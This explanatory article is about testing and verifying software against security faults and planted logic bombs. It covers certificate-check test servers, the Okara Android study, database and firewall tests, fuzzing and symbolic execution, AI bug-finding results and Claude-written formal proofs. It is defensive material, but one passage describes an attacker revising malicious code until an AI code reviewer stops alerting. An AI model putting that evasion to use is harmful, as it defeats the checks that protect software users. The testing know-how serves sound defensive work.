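Running a test can catch a disabled certificate check however unusual the code is, because the test checks what the program does, while scanners and reviewers have to recognize the mistake in the code. Most test suites still miss this fault. A typical test for the example system starts the database, connects to db.internal and checks that an order comes back. It passes even with certificate validation off, because it only checks that the client accepts the right server. To test whether the client rejects a wrong server, a developer has to set up a server with a certificate the client should refuse.

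### Four servers that a client should refuse

The developer creates a private certificate authority for testing and points the name db.internal at five test servers in turn. The first is correct. Each of the others has exactly one fault, so a refusal shows which check worked. With libpq, PostgreSQL's own client library, the results should be:

| Test server | `require` | `verify-ca` | `verify-full` |
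|---|---|---|---|
| Correct certificate from the test authority | Connects | Connects | Connects |
| Untrusted issuer: right name, unknown authority | Connects | Refuses | Refuses |
| Wrong hostname: test authority, other name | Connects | Connects | Refuses |
| Expired certificate: otherwise correct | Connects | Refuses | Refuses |
| Obsolete protocol: offers only TLS 1.1 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

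The last column shows that the client refuses the obsolete protocol under all three settings, as any sound client should. This is because current versions of libpq require TLS 1.2 or later by default. A team that tested only the protocol version would therefore learn nothing about the identity checks.

The `require` column applies to a machine without a root certificate file. That file changes the result, so the tests should run on a copy of the production machine.

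Testing against the correct server matters as much as testing against the faulty ones, because if the test servers have crashed, every connection fails and a poorly written test suite records four successful refusals. The tests should also check that the error concerns the certificate or the protocol, and that the faulty server has received no password or query, because a program can check the server's name too late, after it has started sending data.

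### Okara's tests of Android apps

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Okara*, published in January, ran tests of this kind on tens of thousands of Android apps. Their tool runs each app on an emulated phone, operates its buttons and text boxes, and routes its traffic through a machine that tries three attacks:

1. It presents a certificate from an authority the phone doesn't trust.
2. It presents a genuine certificate for a domain that the attacker owns.
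3. It presents a certificate from an authority that the researchers have installed on the phone. Only an app that insists on a particular certificate or authority, a practice called certificate pinning, will refuse it.

The first two attacks match the untrusted issuer and wrong hostname cases in the table above. The third requires access to the victim's phone, so the researchers count it separately. They did not try expired certificates or obsolete protocols.

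Getting an app to open its connections is the hard part, since it may contact a payment server only when someone pays. To measure this, the researchers first operated 100 popular apps by hand and found 69 vulnerable. With 50 actions per app, random tapping found 68% of those 69, while two language models that looked at the screen and chose what to press found about 80%. Finding every faulty connection was much harder, and no setup found even half of the vulnerable servers that the manual test had found.

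For the large scan, the team used random tapping because it was faster. The tool tested 37,349 apps in eight days, at about two and a half minutes each, and one of the first two attacks worked on 8,374 of them (22.4%). The rate was 39.4% in AppChina, a Chinese app store, but 3.2% in Google Play. Both rates are probably too low, given how much random tapping missed in the smaller test.

In the typical vulnerable app, about a tenth of the connections were open to interception, so testing a single connection would usually have missed the problem. About 79% of the vulnerable connections used TLS 1.3, the current version. Of 100 popular vulnerable apps examined more closely, 39 exposed a login connection and 27 exposed a connection that delivered program code, which an attacker could replace.

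Yang and colleagues trace 41% of the vulnerabilities to libraries from other companies, which means many developers shipped faults they hadn't written. Among 100 vulnerable apps with a long enough version history, the median app was vulnerable for 1,384 days, and only 13% of the apps were ever fixed. The study doesn't separate model-written code from human-written code, but its tests would work equally well on both.

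### Querying the database as a stranger

Database rules need the same treatment: someone should try what a stranger must not be able to do. Suppose the example database has an account called `visitor` for people who haven't logged in. The tester takes a copy of the database that holds alice's two orders and bob's one, logs in as `visitor` and runs these commands, starting from a fresh copy each time:

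```
SELECT count(*) FROM orders;                       -- expect 0 or an error
INSERT INTO orders VALUES ('bob', 'test', 1);      -- expect an error
INSERT INTO orders VALUES ('visitor', 'test', 1);  -- expect an error
UPDATE orders SET price = 0;                       -- expect 0 rows or an error
DELETE FROM orders;                                -- expect 0 rows or an error
```

The third command may add an order from someone who never logged in. The example's policy allows a row if its customer matches the name of the current account, and here both are `visitor`. The database therefore accepts the order if that account has the ordinary table permissions. Removing the account's permission to insert rows fixes this.

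For these tests to work, the table must contain some orders, because an empty table returns zero rows even when it has no protection. The `UPDATE` has no `WHERE` clause because one would make PostgreSQL read the rows to find matches, and so apply the rules for reading as well. A table that hides its rows but lets anyone overwrite them would then look safe. Moltbook's first repair left a related gap in its write access.

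The tester should repeat the commands as alice to see whether she can reach bob's order. Running them from the account that owns the table would not test the policies, because the owner normally bypasses them.

### Computing everything a firewall admits

A firewall test can also try a few connections, but the choice of connections matters a lot. Suppose an administrator has put the broad maintenance rule above the deny rule:

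```
1  allow  from 10.0.1.0/24  to 10.0.2.10  port 5432
2  allow  from 10.0.0.0/16  to 10.0.2.10  any port
3  deny   from 0.0.0.0/0    to 10.0.2.10  port 5432
```

The two obvious tests pass, because the application can reach the database and a machine outside the company can't. Testing with a randomly chosen IPv4 address would reveal the mistake only about once in 66,000 attempts.

Reachability analysis works out the answer for all addresses at once. For port 5432, it starts with every possible source address and goes through the rules in order. Each rule decides the fate of the addresses that match it and that no earlier rule has matched:

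| Rule | Addresses still undecided | Addresses this rule decides | Admitted so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 allow | 4,294,967,296 | 256 | 256 |
| 2 allow | 4,294,967,040 | 65,280 | 65,536 |
| 3 deny | 4,294,901,760 | 4,294,901,760 | 65,536 |

If *Mᵢ* is the set of packets that match rule *i*, the rule decides

*Mᵢ \ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ … ∪ Mᵢ₋₁)*

The policy was to admit the application's 256 addresses, so the rules admit 65,280 too many. If the deny rule came second, it would block every address that rule 1 didn't match, and the total would stay at 256. Real tools do the same calculation for whole packets, including destinations and protocols, and follow them through several firewalls and routers. They store sets of packets as ranges or logical formulas, so they don't have to list billions of packets.

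The analysis needs a stated policy to compare with the result, and it covers only the network described in the files. If someone has changed a rule by hand in a cloud console, the result may be wrong. Testing a few real connections from each part of the network can help reveal such changes.

Researchers began to combine such tools with language models in 2023. Mondal, Tang and colleagues found in *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?* (2023) that GPT-4's drafts were promising but had serious errors in syntax, meaning and network layout. They ran the drafts through verifiers and fed specific error reports back to the model. When GPT-4 translated a configuration from Cisco's format to Juniper's, the system sent ten automatic corrections for each prompt a person had to write. For a policy across several routers, the ratio was six to one. Both tasks ended with verified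 configurations.

*Making Network Configuration Human Friendly* (2023) proposed a similar loop two months later, but in its prototype people still checked the output and wrote the feedback by hand. Taghiyev and Aslanbayli also left reachability queries for future work.

*LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) describes a newer system, Astrogator, which checks whether a model-written program makes the changes to a server that the user wanted. The user confirms a precise statement of the request, and the system compares it with what the code would do. On 1,260 programs, Astrogator verified 83% of the correct ones and caught 92% of the incorrect ones.

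### The chance of hitting a trigger

The tests so far look for faults that are active all the time. To catch a logic bomb, a test has to set off the trigger first. Let *p* be the chance that one random test does so. The test misses with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests all miss with probability (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The chance that at least one hits is therefore

*P(hit) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If the trigger is one particular value of a number in the input, the results depend heavily on the number's size:

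| Size of the number | *p* | Chance of a hit in a million tests | Tests for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 1 in 256 | Almost 100% | About 770 |
| 16 bits | 1 in 65,536 | Almost 100% | About 196,000 |
| 32 bits | 1 in 4.3 billion | 0.02% | About 12.9 billion |

At a thousand tests a second, the tests in the last row would take about five months. For small *p*, the number of tests needed is roughly 3/*p*, so a trigger that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many tests. Theorem, a company that specializes in proving software correct, describes a way to make the testing effort grow only with the logarithm of the rarity in *Systematically generating tests that would have caught Anthropic's top‑K bug*. The method reasons about the program's structure as well as running it.

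A logic bomb set for a future date is harder to catch than any case in the table, because *p* is zero until that date and no number of tests will trigger it. Moving the test machine's clock forward can help a lot. With the clock past the trigger date, 20 queries would almost certainly expose one of the sabotaged NuGet database packages.

The tester still has to choose dates. A single run in a distant year finds a bomb that stays active once it starts, but it would miss the random shutdowns in Sharp7Extend, which stop in June 2028. Testing every day of the next ten years takes about 3,650 runs, which is feasible for a short program. Some runs also need to be long, because Sharp7Extend's other payload starts only after a delay.

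When a tester moves the clock forward to look for logic bombs, valid certificates appear to have expired and a sound client refuses to connect, so the tester needs certificates that are valid on the simulated date. Changing the date would not have triggered Davis Lu's logic bomb. To find it by running the code, a tester would have had to disable Lu's account.

### Coverage, fuzzing and symbolic execution

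A tester can look for code that the tests never ran instead of guessing triggers. Branch coverage records which way each decision in a program went during the tests. For the harmless report function in the first section, ordinary tests would cover only the case where the date is before March 2030. The coverage report would mark the other branch as not run, and a reader who looked there would see the payload.

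Large programs contain a lot of unused branches, mainly for rare errors, so the payload may be one of hundreds. A bomb also doesn't need a branch of its own:

```
modes = ["verify-full", "require"]
connect(sslmode = modes[today >= 1 March 2030])
```

The comparison gives 0 (false) before the date and 1 (true) afterwards, and the program uses that number to pick an item from the list. Both lines run in every test, so the coverage report shows no gaps.

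Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. A modern fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new code and makes small changes to it. This can find the 32-bit trigger if the program, or the fuzzer's modified copy of it, compares the value one byte at a time, because the fuzzer keeps each correct byte and moves on to the next. It needs about 256 guesses per byte, or roughly 1,000 in total, compared with billions to guess the whole value at once. If the program compares a cryptographic hash of the input instead, getting some of the input's bytes right doesn't bring the fuzzer closer to a match.

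Symbolic execution treats inputs as unknowns, like *x* in algebra. It follows each path through the program and collects the conditions for taking it. For the report function, it would treat the date as unknown, find a path that requires a date of 1 March 2030 or later, and use a solver program to find an example. It can handle a plain comparison with a 32-bit value just as easily. It struggles when a program has many paths, and 30 independent yes-or-no decisions already produce about a billion. It also fails when the trigger is checked against a hash, because the solver can't work backwards from the hash to the input.

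Even when these tools reach the payload, they still have to detect that something is wrong. Fuzzers usually look for crashes, and a program that switches from `verify-full` to `require` doesn't crash. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes one remedy, Code-Augur, in which a language model writes rules that the program should always obey and a fuzzer searches for inputs that break them. On two benchmarks, Code-Augur found 34% to 370% more bugs than leading AI agents.

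The best recent comparison of these methods concerns accidental bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), published on 2 December, studied "logic bugs", in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. Despite the similar name, they are not logic bombs, since nobody planted them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) explains that the test used 21 past bugs from four open-source projects, including the database SQLite. The model Claude Mythos 5 received the faulty source code and had to produce an input that made the faulty and repaired versions behave differently. Sometimes it was also told the rule that the bug broke:

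| Method | Found from the code alone | Found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal proofs of correctness | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution led by a model | 0 of 21 | 2 of 21 |

In the last case, the model spotted 13 bugs while reading the code, but the symbolic execution engine confirmed only two. The informal proofs were arguments that no proof checker had verified.

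Knowing the rule helped much more than running the code through a more elaborate tool. For the example system, this suggests giving an AI reviewer a list of things that must never happen, such as an unverified connection or a deletion that depends on the date. The same ranking may not hold for planted code. A date check before a deletion may be easier to spot than a subtle error in a database engine, but whoever plants one has a reason to hide it.

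Newer models also did better at reviewing the code without the rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory may explain some of the improvement, because recent models could recall most of the bugs disclosed through 2024. Of the nine bugs that no model recalled, Mythos 5.2 found five and Sonnet 4.5 found none.

### Why no procedure finds every logic bomb

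Better tools will find more logic bombs, but none can find all of them without mistakes. The argument is short. Suppose a checker could take any program and always answer correctly whether it will ever run a given payload. Take any other program *Q*, and build this one around it:

```
run Q in isolation, ignoring its results
payload()
```

The payload runs if and only if *Q* finishes, so the perfect checker would also determine whether *Q* finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, so the perfect checker can't exist.

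Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, extends the result to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property.

The theorem rules out only a method that works for all programs, so checkers can still be useful. A checker may return "don't know", raise some false alarms or accept only programs written in a restricted style. It may also handle most real programs well.

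### Proofs about 123 libraries

A proof can cover every input to one program, which no number of tests can do. Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a joint project with Theorem. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to the title of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

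The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software, so they already had small programs for feeding them arbitrary input. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report, outlines the process:

1. Claude turned 239 of these test programs into precise mathematical statements.
2. It wrote proofs of the statements for the compiled machine code, in the format of RISC-V processors.
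3. Rocq, a separate proof checker, accepted or rejected each proof.
4. If the library had a bug, Claude repaired it and proved the new version correct.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the property. In simplified form it is:

*for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion*

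The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing them one by one is impossible. The work also found bugs that testing had missed for years. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory.

Proof checking doesn't require anyone to trust Claude's reasoning. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a model can write nonsense without harm, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again. He would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

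Someone still has to choose which property to prove. If a planted payload made one of these libraries overwrite memory on a certain input, the no-crash property would be false, and no valid proof of it could exist. But a payload that returned a slightly wrong image would still let the program exit normally, so the proof would succeed with the logic bomb in place.

A different property would catch the earlier example in which a program stops checking the server's identity:

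*for every date and every request, each connection to db.internal uses verify-full*

No program with the two-line date trick above satisfies this statement, but a program that does satisfy it could still delete every order on 1 March 2030. To rule that out, someone would have to specify which deletions are allowed, and do the same for everything else the program can do. A complete description of the correct behaviour would rule out any payload that departs from it, but few applications have one. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use an application.

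A proof also depends on its assumptions about the environment the program runs in. The proofs for the 123 libraries cover single-threaded programs in a model of Linux, so they don't directly apply to a server that handles many requests in parallel. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes fuzzed a verified version of the compression library zlib and found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the support code that Lean programs need, which the proof didn't cover. Proving facts about the final machine code, as Claude did, leaves fewer gaps of this kind.

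### Livshits's case against relying on either

In a February 2026 paper on security flaws in general, Benjamin Livshits of Imperial College London argued that neither AI checkers nor proofs would solve the problem for most AI-written code. New evidence has since appeared on both claims.

Livshits argues that AI tools that search for flaws can miss the most valuable ones, which lie behind long chains of unlikely conditions. A program has far too many possible paths for any tool to explore them all. A defender also has a limited budget and must avoid breaking anything, while an attacker can concentrate on one target for as long as it takes. When a tool finds nothing, Livshits writes, it has often just not reached the flaw.

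Anthropic's results bear this out, since even its best model missed six of the 21 bugs. But a clean result is still worth something. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a program contains a serious bug, and the reviewer would find it 71% of the time, as Mythos 5.2 did in that test. If the reviewer finds nothing, the chance falls to

*(0.10 × 0.29) ÷ (0.10 × 0.29 + 0.90) ≈ 3%*

The 10% figure is invented, and a rate measured on 21 old bugs may not hold for other programs. The evidence is even weaker if an attacker has run the same reviewer on their malicious code and revised the code until the alerts stopped.

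Systems that try to prove code correct, such as Astrogator, need a person to confirm what the code should do and to deal with the cases that the system can't decide. Livshits thinks this fits badly with vibe coding, where people tend to accept every change without reading it. Such a person would probably approve a faulty specification just as quickly.

The 123 libraries are partial evidence against this objection. Claude started from existing test programs and a property that suits almost any software, so no user had to write a specification from scratch. But the libraries' developers had already done some of that work, which a beginner with a new website would still have to do. Standard properties, such as a rule that every connection must verify the server, could help the beginner too. However, no standard property can specify which customers should see which orders, so Livshits's objection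 still applies to rules of that kind.

Livshits would rather prevent the flaws while the model is writing, by strictly limiting the code it can produce. He favours diffusion models for this because they work on the whole program at once. An ordinary language model writes from beginning to end, so until it finishes, a missing check may still come later. Livshits also notes that most security fixes are small and local, often one or two lines, so a generator could insert many of them automatically.

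A code generator could handle missing TLS checks well by adding the hostname check to every Java socket. This approach would do much less against logic bombs, because date comparisons and delete commands are ordinary code that many legitimate programs need.
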